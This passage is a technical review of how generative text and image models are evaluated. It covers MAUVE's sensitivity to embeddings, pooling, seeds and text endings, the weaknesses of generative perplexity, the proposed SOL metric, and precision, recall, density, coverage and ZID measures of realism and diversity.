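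Kornhardt and colleagues demonstrated this with two sizes of ELF, a diffusion language model that refines continuous embeddings and converts them to tokens only at the last step (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, *ELF*, 2026). The medium and large versions differed by 0.168 in MAUVE. Removing the last eight tokens from every generated and human text shrank the gap to 0.024. It also reduced the share of the large model's texts that ended with a full stop from 54.1% to 2.7%. The real-to-real baseline hardly changed, with scores of 0.962 and 0.965.

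They ran a second test on DUO, a diffusion model that starts from random tokens and revises them repeatedly. With a partly greedy sampler, the final tokens of its texts varied too little, about as much as a choice among 150 equally likely tokens, compared with 715 for human texts. The experimenters weighted the texts, without changing them, so that each final token became as common as in the human set. This raised MAUVE from 0.492 to 0.591. With DUO's ordinary sampler, whose final tokens were already varied, weighting raised it only from 0.836 to 0.843.

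Mean pooling, an alternative, averages the network's states over all the tokens. This removes the special role of the last token but can produce very different scores. Kornhardt and colleagues inserted a meaningless marker at random places in real web documents, once for every ten words. MAUVE for the damaged texts was 0.656 with last-token embeddings and 0.062 with mean pooling, while undamaged texts scored 0.97 with both. A paper that names the embedding model but not the pooling method therefore omits a setting that can change the score tenfold.

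### Random seeds

MAUVE scores vary with the random seeds used to generate the texts and to run k-means. Pillutla and colleagues generated each set of texts five times. With nucleus sampling, GPT-2 XL averaged 0.940 with a standard deviation of 0.006, and GPT-2 Large averaged 0.936 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The difference of 0.004 between the averages is smaller than the standard deviation for XL.

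Clustering adds noise even when the texts stay the same. After the eight-token cut, Kornhardt and colleagues clustered each ELF model's texts with three seeds. The medium model scored 0.823 (standard deviation 0.017) and the large model 0.798 (0.013). If these spreads are typical and roughly Gaussian, comparing the models with one clustering each would reverse their order about one time in eight. Repeating the clustering takes only minutes once the embeddings exist, so there is little reason to report a single run.

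### Scores of 0.01 and 0.84 on the same corpus

Published MAUVE values can differ widely, as two papers from 2026 show. Both compare 5,000 generated texts with 5,000 texts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (Miele, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests MDLM, a diffusion model that starts with every token hidden and reveals them in steps. It also tests its own method, CoFRe, which applies one block of layers repeatedly to save memory. The table includes generative perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the generated texts are to GPT-2 Large. The computing budget is the number of times a layer runs per text.

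| Generator | Source | Generative perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, budget 96 | Miele and colleagues | 830.8 | 0.0106 |
| MDLM, budget 768 | Miele and colleagues | 143.9 | 0.0096 |
| CoFRe, budget 192 | Miele and colleagues | 65.2 | 0.0142 |
| CoFRe, budget 768 | Miele and colleagues | 37.8 | 0.0107 |
| DUO, ordinary sampler | Kornhardt and colleagues | 62.3 or 76.9, depending on the version | 0.836 |

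MDLM and CoFRe have the scores of 0.01, and DUO and ELF have the high scores. No generator appears in both groups, so we can't measure the effect of the settings directly. But CoFRe at a budget of 192 has about the same generative perplexity under GPT-2 Large as DUO, while DUO's MAUVE is 59 times higher. Generative perplexity is a crude measure of quality, but a real difference that large would be surprising. With c = 5, a score of 0.014 would put CoFRe in the same range as GPT-2's looping greedy outputs.

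Differences in the settings are a more likely explanation. Miele and colleagues report the number of texts with their scores, but not the embedding model, the pooling method, the number of clusters or the text length. The format of the texts may also matter. MDLM was trained on blocks of 1,024 tokens that join several documents, so its outputs can begin and end in the middle of a document. If the human texts were whole documents, their last-token embeddings would differ from those of the outputs even if the generator were perfect. Kornhardt and colleagues avoid this by preparing the human texts in the same way as each model's training data. A real-to-real baseline, with real blocks in place of the generated ones, would show whether the format was responsible.

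Miele and colleagues report that CoFRe beats MDLM at every budget, but the gaps are only 0.001 to 0.004, lie at the compressed end of the scale, and have no error bars. MDLM's MAUVE also stayed flat while its generative perplexity fell from 831 to 144. The score seems to have reached its floor, where even a large improvement no longer changes it.

### What a MAUVE report must state

A MAUVE score can be compared with another only if the settings match. A report should state:

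- the number of human and machine texts, and the number of clusters k;
- the source of the human texts, and whether they are whole documents or blocks in the same format as the generated ones;
- the prompts, their length, and whether they count as part of the text;
- the maximum text length, and how many tokens the embedding model actually reads;
- the embedding model and its version, and whether the embedding comes from the last token or an average over all tokens;
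- the treatment of the embeddings before clustering, such as the 90% variance rule and the scaling to length 1;
- the clustering algorithm, its number of restarts, and any smoothing of the counts;
- the scaling constant c, even when it is the usual 5;
- the generator's decoding algorithm and its settings;
- the average and standard deviation over several generation seeds and several clustering seeds;
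- the real-to-real baseline for the same settings, which should be about 0.97 with 5,000 texts, 500 clusters and c = 5;
- for close comparisons, the ranking with a second embedding model and a second value of k.

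## What MAUVE detects in text and what it misses

With the settings fixed, a fault lowers MAUVE only if it changes how the generated texts spread over the clusters. Looping text clearly changes that spread, but ten random words at the start of every text may hardly change it.

### The original tests on GPT-2

Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE in 2021 on GPT-2 and Grover, which write much worse than current models. They chose comparisons with known answers: larger models write better than smaller ones, greedy decoding gets stuck repeating itself, and nucleus sampling usually beats ancestral sampling. The table shows their results for GPT-2 continuing web articles. The perplexity gap is the difference in perplexity between generated and human text under a fixed language model, so a smaller gap should be better. The last column is a score fitted to human preferences.

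| Generator | MAUVE | Perplexity gap | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, nucleus sampling | 0.940 | 1.5 | 15.7 |
| GPT-2 Large, nucleus sampling | 0.936 | 0.9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium, nucleus sampling | 0.915 | 8.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-2 Small, nucleus sampling | 0.878 | 11.2 | −15.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ancestral sampling | 0.882 | 19.3 | 9.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, greedy decoding | 0.016 | 11.3 | not rated |
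| Adversarial sampler | 0.06 | 0.05 | not rated |

MAUVE correctly ranks the four model sizes and the three decoding algorithms. The perplexity gap wrongly ranks greedy decoding above ancestral sampling. It also fails completely on the adversarial sampler, which fills the first 15% of each text with random tokens, then picks each further token to bring the running perplexity as close as possible to that of human text.

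MAUVE is less reliable when both the model and the decoding algorithm change. GPT-2 Medium with nucleus sampling has a higher MAUVE than GPT-2 XL with ancestral sampling, but people preferred the XL model's text.

Another test varied the length of the texts. GPT-2's output tends to drift off topic as it gets longer, so longer texts should score worse. MAUVE fell steadily with length for every model size. A Fréchet distance on text embeddings also fell, but a lower distance indicates better text, so this measure wrongly rated the longer texts as better.

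Scale may explain this failure. At each length, the human and generated texts have the same maximum length. If the embeddings of longer texts lie closer together, the Fréchet distance shrinks too. The cluster shares would stay the same, because k-means would find the same clusters on a smaller scale.

### What eight settings can prove

For the human study, Pillutla and colleagues combined each of the four GPT-2 sizes with both ancestral and nucleus sampling, and added human text as a ninth setting, giving 36 pairs of settings. They collected 90 ratings for each pair from a pool of 214 crowdworkers. Each worker read the opening of a web article with two continuations and compared the continuations on a five-point scale. The texts were at most 256 tokens long.

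A Bradley–Terry model then turned the preferences into one score per setting, fitted so that the difference between two settings' scores gives the log odds that people prefer one to the other. The table shows how two automatic measures' rankings of the machine settings correlate with the rankings from these scores.

| Criterion | MAUVE | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.952 | 0.810 |
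| Sensible | 0.857 | 0.738 |
| Interesting | 0.810 | 0.643 |

The correlations cover only the eight machine settings, so a value of 0.952 means that two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order. Its rough 95% interval is 0.74 to 0.99, and the interval for generative perplexity's 0.810 is 0.22 to 0.97. All eight settings are versions of GPT-2, so any measure that rises with the model's size would correlate fairly well.

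Pillutla and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish generated texts from human ones. Texts from generators with higher MAUVE scores were harder to detect, with rank correlations of 0.956 for news and 0.893 for stories. But the classifier for stories was GPT-2 Large, which also supplied MAUVE's embeddings, so the two measures may share weaknesses.

### Generative perplexity

Generative perplexity is the perplexity of generated text under a fixed outside model, usually GPT-2 Large. Papers normally report it without subtracting the value for human text, and treat lower values as better. It became the standard score for diffusion language models because their exact likelihood is impractical to compute. A diffusion model can reach the same text through an enormous number of intermediate versions, and the likelihood is a sum over all of them.

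Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain why a low value can be misleading. Let G be the generator's distribution over texts and R the judging model's. The logarithm of generative perplexity, before dividing by the number of tokens, is

average of −ln R(text) = H(G) + KL(G|R)

H(G) is the entropy of the generator, which measures how varied its texts are. A generator can therefore lower its perplexity by matching the judging model more closely or by producing less varied text.

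Suppose the judging model gives three texts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A generator that copies these probabilities exactly has KL(G|R) = 0 and H(G) = 1.03, so its score is e^1.03 = 2.8. A generator that always produces the first text has KL(G|R) = ln 2 and H(G) = 0, so it gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 2.0.

Kornhardt and colleagues showed the same effect with real web texts. When they replaced a growing share of 3,000 texts with copies of a single one, generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, because the formula does not penalise repetition itself. The size of the improvement depends on the copied text, and copying one less predictable than average would have raised the perplexity.

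The formula also favors text that resembles the judging model's output, whether or not that output resembles human writing. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 and scored their texts with the original models. Scored with GPT-2 Small, the small model's texts had the lowest perplexity, 21.1, compared with 24.4 for the large model's. Scored with OPT-2.7b, a larger model from another family, the small model's texts had a perplexity of 24.2 and the large model's 17.2.

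Even nonsense can get a good score, meaning a low perplexity, if it consists of common phrases. Tianxing He and colleagues strung together random picks from the ten most frequent four-token phrases in Wikipedia articles. The resulting text had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for the articles themselves.

### Nonsense with a good perplexity

Many papers, such as *Consistent Diffusion Language Models* (Amin, Gao and colleagues, 2026), report token entropy alongside generative perplexity to guard against repetition. Token entropy measures how varied the tokens are within each text, averaged over the texts. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) defends the combination, arguing that the two numbers correspond to the two parts of a KL divergence from the reference distribution.

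Franca and Tong object that token entropy does not measure how texts differ from one another. A generator that always returns the same text has high token entropy as long as that text uses many different words. To show this, they built four generators that need no training. One, Periodic-400, repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency. Another, Mirror, fills half a text with random common tokens and then repeats them.

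| Source of the texts | Generative perplexity | Token entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText articles | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid (diffusion model) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion model) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| Ordinary left-to-right language model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |

Periodic-400 produces the same meaningless list every time, yet it has a better perplexity than Plaid and the highest token entropy in the table. Its MAUVE score is at the bottom of the scale, and none of the four nonsense generators scored above 0.010. Perplexity can also be misleading for trained generators. Of the 12 in the comparison, CoBit-M has the best perplexity but the worst MAUVE, because its texts are too similar to each other.

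Results like these are a good reason to report MAUVE alongside generative perplexity, as some papers on diffusion language models now do. Generative perplexity still gives some information about fluency. Among the 12 trained generators, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the judgments of Nemotron, a large language model that compared pairs of texts.

### Newer human ratings

Franca and Tong also asked nine people to compare texts from these 12 generators and collected 300 usable judgements. Their published scores allow the same check as in the GPT-2 study. The rank correlation with the human ratings is 0.39 for MAUVE and 0.66 for generative perplexity.

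This does not mean that generative perplexity is the better measure, because the raters judged fluency from only the first 35 words of each text. They had little chance to notice a text drifting off topic, and no chance to notice a generator repeating itself across texts. Each generator also took part in fewer than 50 comparisons, and with 12 generators a correlation of 0.39 could easily be due to chance. Still, the result shows that the correlation of 0.952 from the GPT-2 study doesn't necessarily hold for other generators and other ways of asking people.

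None of these studies compares MAUVE with human opinion of current chat models. Such a test would need a suitable reference set, because human answers on the web differ from a chat model's replies in length, layout and tone. Those differences would lower the model's MAUVE score even if readers preferred its replies.

### The clusters do most of the work

Pillutla and colleagues attribute MAUVE's success to the divergence curve. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, tested this by changing the divergence and the clusters separately. They computed five divergences, including both directions of KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the area under MAUVE's divergence curve, first from cluster histograms and then from estimated probabilities of whole texts. They compared the results with the human ratings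 from the GPT-2 study.

All five matched human judgments better when computed from clusters. Among the cluster versions, KL(Q|P) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence did slightly better than MAUVE's area. The divergence curve therefore seems unnecessary for ranking these generators, though the evidence again comes from only eight settings.

The clusters also approximate the full distributions poorly. For all four sizes of GPT-2, Pimentel and colleagues found a negative correlation between the probability the model gives a text and the probability of the cluster the text falls in. They conclude that MAUVE works because the clusters ignore features that matter little for judging text quality.

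To find out what the clusters ignore, they compared 2,500 human articles with another 2,500 that they had altered:

- Removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect. By every cluster-based divergence, these texts were closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's were.
- Cutting the texts to a third of their length had a larger effect.
- Exchanging the first halves of different articles raised the divergences noticeably, so the clusters reflect coherence to some degree.
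- Removing all the common function words, or shuffling all the words, made the texts look completely different from the originals.

Any reader would notice missing articles. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that MAUVE's insensitivity to such surface features may help when comparing good generators, which rarely make basic grammatical mistakes. But it could also let a generator with an unusual grammatical fault get a good score.

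Franca and Tong reached a similar conclusion with newer generators. They combined five embedding models with four distances: MAUVE, the Fréchet distance, the energy distance and MMD. For any one embedding model, the four distances ranked 16 generators almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.97, but changing the embedding model could move a generator from second place to ninth. The correlation is somewhat inflated because four of the 16 generators produced nonsense and were easy to rank last.

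The Fréchet distance did well here despite failing the earlier length test. All the texts had the same maximum length, and the experimenters had rescaled the embeddings, so a change of scale could not distort the result. The distance did worse on unscaled features from BERT, an older language model. Six of the trained generators had Fréchet distances between 368.8 and 372.2 on those features, while their MAUVE scores ranged from 0.609 to 0.925.

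*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), a longer paper on MAUVE, also found that the metric's performance depends on the embedding. MAUVE worked with embeddings from several kinds of language model, but performed poorly with features that only recorded which short word sequences a text contained.

### Damage at the start or in the middle

He et al. tested MAUVE on human-written texts that they had damaged in known places. They took 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens each, using half as the reference set and half as the texts to score. In each text to be scored, they either shuffled ten consecutive tokens or replaced them with random ones. They then computed MAUVE with two embedding models.

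| Damage to ten tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 Large | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Random tokens at the start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Random tokens in the middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| Random tokens at the end | 0.005 | 0.036 |
| Shuffled at the start | 0.916 | 0.342 |
| Shuffled in the middle | 0.943 | 0.603 |
| Shuffled at the end | 0.020 | 0.242 |

With the default GPT-2 Large embeddings, the same damage can lower the score by 0.01 or by nearly its full value, depending on where in the text it occurs. The standard embedding is the model's state at the last token, and He and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large mostly attends to nearby tokens. RoBERTa attends to particular tokens wherever they are in the text.

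Changing only 4% of each text can lower MAUVE to 0.005 because every text has the same fault. If the embedding captures this fault, all the damaged texts can end up in clusters without any human texts. The same fault in only a tenth of the texts would lower MAUVE far less.

When the experimenters swapped sentences within each paragraph but left the last one in place, MAUVE did not fall reliably with either GPT-2 or RoBERTa embeddings. It did with embeddings from ELECTRA, a network trained to spot replaced words, but that version penalised missing articles and prepositions very heavily. Since the networks have different weaknesses, using a second embedding model is a sensible precaution that takes little extra work.

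### Comparing every token with SOL

Kornhardt and colleagues confirmed in October 2026 that MAUVE barely reacts to random tokens at the start of a text. They propose SOL (sliced optimal transport for language), which uses the network's state at every token:

1. Run each text through a fixed language model and keep the state at every token. Each text becomes a cloud of points.
2. Choose a random direction and project every point onto it. Each text is now a list of numbers, which we sort.
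3. Choose random weights for the positions in the sorted list, and take the weighted average. Each text is now a single number.
4. Sort these numbers for the human and generated sets, pair them in order, and average the squared differences.
5. Repeat for many directions and sets of weights, average the results, take the square root, and multiply by the square root of the number of features.

Suppose each token has one feature, with values 1, 2 and 3 in a human text and 2, 2 and 2 in a generated text. Both texts average 2, so mean pooling can't distinguish them. Weighting the sorted values by −1, 0 and 1 gives averages of 0.67 and 0, which do distinguish them. The method can also compare texts of different lengths, because it stretches every sorted list to the same range.

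SOL is zero only when the two sets contain the same texts in the same proportions, provided the network gives different texts different final states. Kornhardt and colleagues recommend features from Dream, a diffusion language model whose states depend on the tokens before and after each position. With GPT-2 Large features, SOL still responds more strongly to damage in some places than in others.

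In the test with copies of a single web text, SOL rose sharply while generative perplexity improved. In another test, the reference set mixed world news and sport. SOL rose when the experimenters removed the sports articles and when they added two further topics, so it responds to both missing and extra kinds of text.

MAUVE should also detect the first fault, many copies of one text. Suppose human texts are spread evenly over 500 clusters, half the generated texts are copies of one text, and the other half match the human distribution. MAUVE is then only about 0.28. The test with copies therefore counts more against generative perplexity than against MAUVE.

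For a direct comparison, Kornhardt and colleagues generated new texts from the eight GPT-2 settings and reused the human ratings from 2021. They report worst-case rank correlations:

| Criterion | MAUVE, GPT-2 Large | SOL, GPT-2 Large | MAUVE, Dream | SOL, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.952 |
| Sensible | 0.762 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.905 |
| Interesting | 0.714 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.762 |

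With eight settings, the correlation can only change in steps of about 0.024. On GPT-2 Large features, SOL leads by one or two steps, which is too small to mean much. With Dream, it leads by three steps for human-like text and five for sensible text, but has no lead for interesting text. SOL looks promising for detecting faults early in a text, but these ratings are weak evidence that it ranks generators better.

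Some diffusion models also compare differently under SOL than under generative perplexity. LangFlow has a better generative perplexity than the rival model vMF, 36.9 against 43.6, but their SOL scores are almost equal at 30.5 and 30.4. Both are still far from the 2.1 that real text scores against other real text.

### Scores close to 1

MAUVE also separates very good generators poorly. Suppose that most of a generator's texts follow the human distribution and the rest fall in clusters that contain no human texts. With c = 5, the score depends only on the share that falls outside:

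| Share of generated texts outside the human clusters | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 2% | 0.995 |
| 5% | 0.975 |
| 18% | 0.786 |
| 20% | 0.751 |

The scores are higher than in the earlier example with a 20% mismatch because the generator in that example also missed a fifth of the human texts. The first 2% of bad texts lowers the score by only about 0.005, whereas going from 18% to 20% lowers it by 0.035. The real-to-real baseline is about 0.97 at the usual settings, so a generator that fails once in 50 texts would be hard to tell from a perfect one.

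Long prompts should put more generators in this range, since the prompt normally counts as part of both texts. If the prompt makes up half the tokens, only the other half can differ, so any generator that continues the text sensibly should score close to 1.

### A test with known probabilities

The true probabilities of ordinary text are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether a high MAUVE score is justified. In February 2026, Tang, Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* by creating an artificial source of text, a Markov chain in which each token depends only on the one before, with probabilities estimated from web text.

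A diffusion language model normally uses a trained network to predict the hidden tokens. Tang and colleagues replaced the network's predictions with the exact probabilities from the chain, so any remaining error came from the sampling method. These sampling methods save time by filling in several positions at once. If "New York" and "San Diego" are equally likely, filling in the two words independently gives "New Diego" or "San York" half the time, even though the probabilities for each position are correct.

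With few sampling steps, pairs of neighbouring tokens were often wrong. But for several versions of ReMDM, a method that can hide tokens again and revise them, MAUVE stayed high and changed little with the number of steps, so it would not have shown that the faster samplers were producing the wrong distribution.

MAUVE did detect a loss of variety in another sampler. When the experimenters made that sampler favour likely tokens too strongly, MAUVE dropped sharply, while generative perplexity improved. In a simple left-to-right generator, the same change cut generative perplexity from 688.4 to 1.27 as the text lost nearly all its variety.

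Text from such a chain is mostly incoherent even when the sampler is perfect, so a few more wrong pairs may hardly change its embedding. The same errors might stand out more in fluent text. Tang and colleagues also used only 512 texts per setting, which usually makes the clusters coarse. For a sampler that fills in many tokens at once, it is therefore worth checking directly how often neighbouring words don't fit together.

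## Measuring realism and diversity separately

FID and MAUVE each combine realism and diversity into one number, so we need at least two numbers to find out which of the two a generator lacks.

### Equal scores for opposite faults

FID stays the same if we swap the real and generated sets, so it can't show which of them has more variety. In the one-feature example, a generator with half the right spread had the same FID as one with too much.

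In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) found that trained models with different faults can have similar FIDs. They compared two GANs trained on handwritten digits, with FIDs of 32 and 29. One produced convincing digits but left some out, while the other produced all ten but badly. The researchers also created both faults deliberately, using photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes as the reference. A set with only four of those classes had a similar FID to a set with all five plus a class not in the reference.

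MAUVE has the same problem. Exchanging the human and machine texts reflects the divergence curve across the diagonal, which leaves its area unchanged. Suppose that the clusters correspond to kinds of text:

| Kind of text | People | Narrow generator | Noisy generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 40% | 50% | 32% |
| Recipes | 40% | 50% | 32% |
| Poems | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Gibberish | 0% | 0% | 20% |

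Both generators have a MAUVE score of 0.75, even though the narrow one never writes a poem and the noisy one writes gibberish a fifth of the time.

### Precision and recall as a curve

Precision is the share of generated samples that could have come from the real source. Recall is the share of real samples that the generator could have produced. Sajjadi and colleagues define both by splitting the real distribution P and the generated distribution Q into a common part and a remainder:

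P = recall × common part + (1 − recall) × what the generator misses

Q = precision × common part + (1 − precision) × what the generator adds

For the narrow generator, the common part is half news and half recipes. This part accounts for all of the generator's texts and 80% of human texts, so the generator's precision is 1 and its recall is 0.8. For the noisy generator, the common part is the whole human distribution, so its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1.

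There is often more than one way to split the distributions. If people write 50% news and 50% recipes and a generator writes 80% and 20%, we could say that it adds too much news or that it misses some recipes. Sajjadi and colleagues allow for both by calculating a curve. For each positive number λ, they add up over the clusters

precision = sum of min(λP, Q), and recall = precision/λ

In this example, λ = 1.6 gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.625, while λ = 0.4 gives a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1. At λ = 1, both are 0.7. For images, the researchers group the Inception features of both sets into 20 clusters and average the curves over several clustering runs.

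### Reading MAUVE's curve

MAUVE's divergence curve also contains the information that its area discards. Each point has a realism coordinate and a diversity coordinate, and λ is now the human share of the blend. The narrow and noisy generators have these points:

| λ | Narrow generator (realism, diversity) | Noisy generator (realism, diversity) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.90, 0.23) | (0.99, 0.37) |
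| 0.5 | (0.59, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.59) |
| 0.9 | (0.37, 0.99) | (0.23, 0.90) |

A small λ is best for measuring diversity, because the blend is then mostly generated text and contains few of the texts that the generator misses. The narrow generator does worse there, with 0.23 against the noisy generator's 0.37. The noisy generator does worse at a large λ, which is best for measuring realism because the blend is mostly human text.

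The middle of the curve can be misleading. At λ = 0.5, the narrow generator has the lower realism coordinate because it writes news and recipes a quarter more often than people do, even though people could have written every one of its texts. The extreme ends are also unreliable, since a single cluster that is empty by chance can make a coordinate zero. Points such as λ = 0.1 and 0.9 are more reliable, especially when compared with the same points on a curve for two sets of human texts.

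Pillutla and colleagues read the curve this way to distinguish the smallest Grover's two sampling methods, whose areas were almost equal.

It also helps to list the clusters with many human texts but few generated ones, and the reverse, and to read some texts from each. In this example, this would reveal that poems are missing from the generated texts, which the curve can't show.

### Nearest-neighbour precision and recall

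The clustering method can rate good images as unrealistic. GAN users often apply truncation, which keeps the random input close to its average and so gives better but less varied images. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found that the clustering method wrongly gave a heavily truncated StyleGAN the lowest precision of four versions. They suspect that truncation packs many images into a small region, which then forms clusters containing no real images.

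Their method uses distances between neighbouring images instead of clusters:

1. Embed 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images with VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier.
2. Around each real embedding, draw a ball that reaches its third-nearest real neighbour.
3. Precision is the share of generated embeddings that lie in at least one of these balls.
4. Around each generated embedding, draw a ball that reaches its third-nearest generated neighbour.
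5. Recall is the share of real embeddings that lie in at least one of the generated balls.

Suppose there is one feature, and each ball reaches only the nearest neighbour. The real images have values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the generated ones have 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.1. Each real ball has radius 1, so together they cover 0 to 6, and the precision is 5/5. The generated balls have radii of only 0.2 or 0.3. They contain only the real images at 1 and 2, so the recall is 2/5.

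This method's results matched the pictures for all four versions of StyleGAN. The heavily truncated version had high precision and low recall. Two of the other versions had similar FIDs, although one produced good faces with moderate variety and the other produced almost only broken faces. Precision was much lower for the version with broken faces.

BigGAN's pictures of lemons and broccoli had quite good FIDs but very low recall. Real photographs of lemons don't vary much, so a generator can miss most of that variation without raising its FID much.

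*Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (Sykes, Simon and Rabin, 2024) connects the two approaches. The nearest-neighbour measures estimate the extreme values of a precision-recall curve, and the same neighbourhoods can be used to recover the whole curve.

### One outlier, and the repair

Suppose the generator in the one-feature example produces a nonsense image at 9 instead of its image at 2.1. The nonsense image's nearest generated neighbour is at 1.8, so its ball has a radius of 7.2 and contains the real images at 2, 3, 4 and 5. Recall rises from 0.4 to 1, although the generator has become worse.

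*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proposes two replacements that use only the balls around real images. Density is the average number of these balls that contain a generated image, divided by k, the number of neighbours used to set each ball's radius. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated image.

| Generated values | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
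|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8, 9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Density and coverage both fall when the nonsense picture appears, as they should. Density can exceed 1, and here it starts at 2 because every generated value lies in the balls around two real values.

An outlier among the real images inflates precision. Its ball is huge, and precision counts any generated image inside it as realistic. Density reduces this effect because an image that lies in only one ball adds just 1/k to the total.

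For two random samples from the same distribution, density averages exactly 1. Coverage averages about 1 − 1/2^k when the samples are large and equal in size. A real image is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours in the pooled samples are all real, which has probability about 1/2^k because each neighbour is equally likely to be real or generated. With k = 5, the expected coverage is 0.969, which serves as the real-to-real baseline. Precision and recall have no such formula. When Naeem and colleagues compared identical Gaussians with 64 features, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97.

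They also tested the effect of outliers using pictures from StyleGAN. Adding the most isolated tenth or so of its pictures, many of them distorted, raised recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, but raised coverage by less than 2%. In another test, they gradually replaced a varied set of handwritten digits with zeros. Coverage fell steadily, but recall did not change until more than 90% of the digits were zeros.

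### Testing the measures themselves

Density and coverage have faults too. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of realism and diversity measures with 14 checks on artificial data. Every measure, including precision, recall, density and coverage, failed many of the checks. In one check, the two distributions were uniform over cubes that overlapped by a fifth, so the measures should have been close to 0.2. In another, the real and generated points lay on spheres of different sizes that never touched, so the measures should have been low. Real embeddings are less extreme than some of these cases, but they can combine several of the problems.

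Other papers explain individual failures:

- Coverage needs only one generated image per ball. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) describes a test in which coverage stayed at 1 while the generated samples became steadily more varied.
- In high-dimensional features, a few points are close to a great many others. *GICDM* (2026) reports that such hubs inflate coverage when they are generated images, while realistic images in other regions can lie in no real ball at all.
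- A larger sample of real images should represent the reference set better, but *The Fault in Our Metrics* found that nearest-neighbour diversity measures do not reflect this correctly.

Chen also used the missing-class tests, in which FID did well, to evaluate density, recall and coverage. The table adds results for two changes in spread, again with 200 real embeddings in each set. A test no better than chance would report a change in about 5% of trials.

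| Change to the real embeddings | FID | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 10 classes missing | 93% | 6% | 10% | 86% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, half of 200 classes missing | 94% | 5% | 28% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, pulled 5% towards the mean | 8% | 96% | 68% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, random noise added | 7% | 86% | 26% | 39% |

None of the three matched FID at detecting missing classes, and coverage came close only on CIFAR-10. Density was by far the best at detecting small changes in spread. Recall and coverage therefore supplement FID, and a good value of either doesn't prove that nothing is missing.

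The number of generated images also has to stay fixed. In a test on brain scans, *M3-Score* reports the effect of removing 80% of the generated images. Recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308, because the remaining images were farther apart and the balls around them grew. Coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152. The researchers removed images at random, so no kind of scan disappeared, although the paper presents this as a test of mode dropping. Both changes are effects of sample size, and the fall in coverage does not mean that the generator had become less varied.

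Recall is also noisier, because each new sample changes the balls as well as the images. Dufour and colleagues found that the standard deviation of recall over repeated samples was about twice the value expected from counting 50,000 independent images. The standard deviation of coverage was slightly below the expected value.

### A readout with a sign

In August 2026, Chen proposed ZID, a test that also reports whether the generated images have too little or too much spread. The calculation for the direction is roughly this:

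1. Pool the real and generated embeddings and compute the similarity of every pair.
2. Add up the similarities among real images, and subtract the sum for generated images.
3. Compare the result with what random relabelling of the images would give.

A negative value means the generated images are more alike than the real ones. Suppose the real values are −2, 0 and 2 and the generated values are −1, 0 and 1. The average distance between two images is 2.67 for the real set and 1.33 for the generated set, so the readout is negative. Swapping the sets would make the readout positive but leave FID unchanged.

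ZID uses three measures of similarity. It reports a direction only if the difference is statistically significant and the measures that respond to it give it the same sign.

Chen applied this to DiT-XL/2, an ImageNet diffusion model, at four guidance scales from 1 (no guidance) to 8. The results for one of the six classes, with 500 real and 500 generated images, were:

| Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall | Signed readout |
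|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121.0 | 0.410 | 0.731 | +44.7 |
| 2 | 76.4 | 0.692 | 0.535 | −5.9 |
| 4 | 92.0 | 0.812 | 0.342 | −71.5 |
| 8 | 121.3 | 0.772 | 0.111 | −128.3 |

The FIDs at scales 1 and 8 are almost equal, but for opposite reasons. The pictures made without guidance (scale 1) were too spread out and often unrealistic, while those made at scale 8 were too similar to each other.

All six classes had too much spread at scale 1 and too little at scales 2, 4 and 8. FID was lowest, and therefore best, at scale 2 in every class, even though the spread there was already too small. The small samples may partly explain this, since the bias in FID favours narrower sets.

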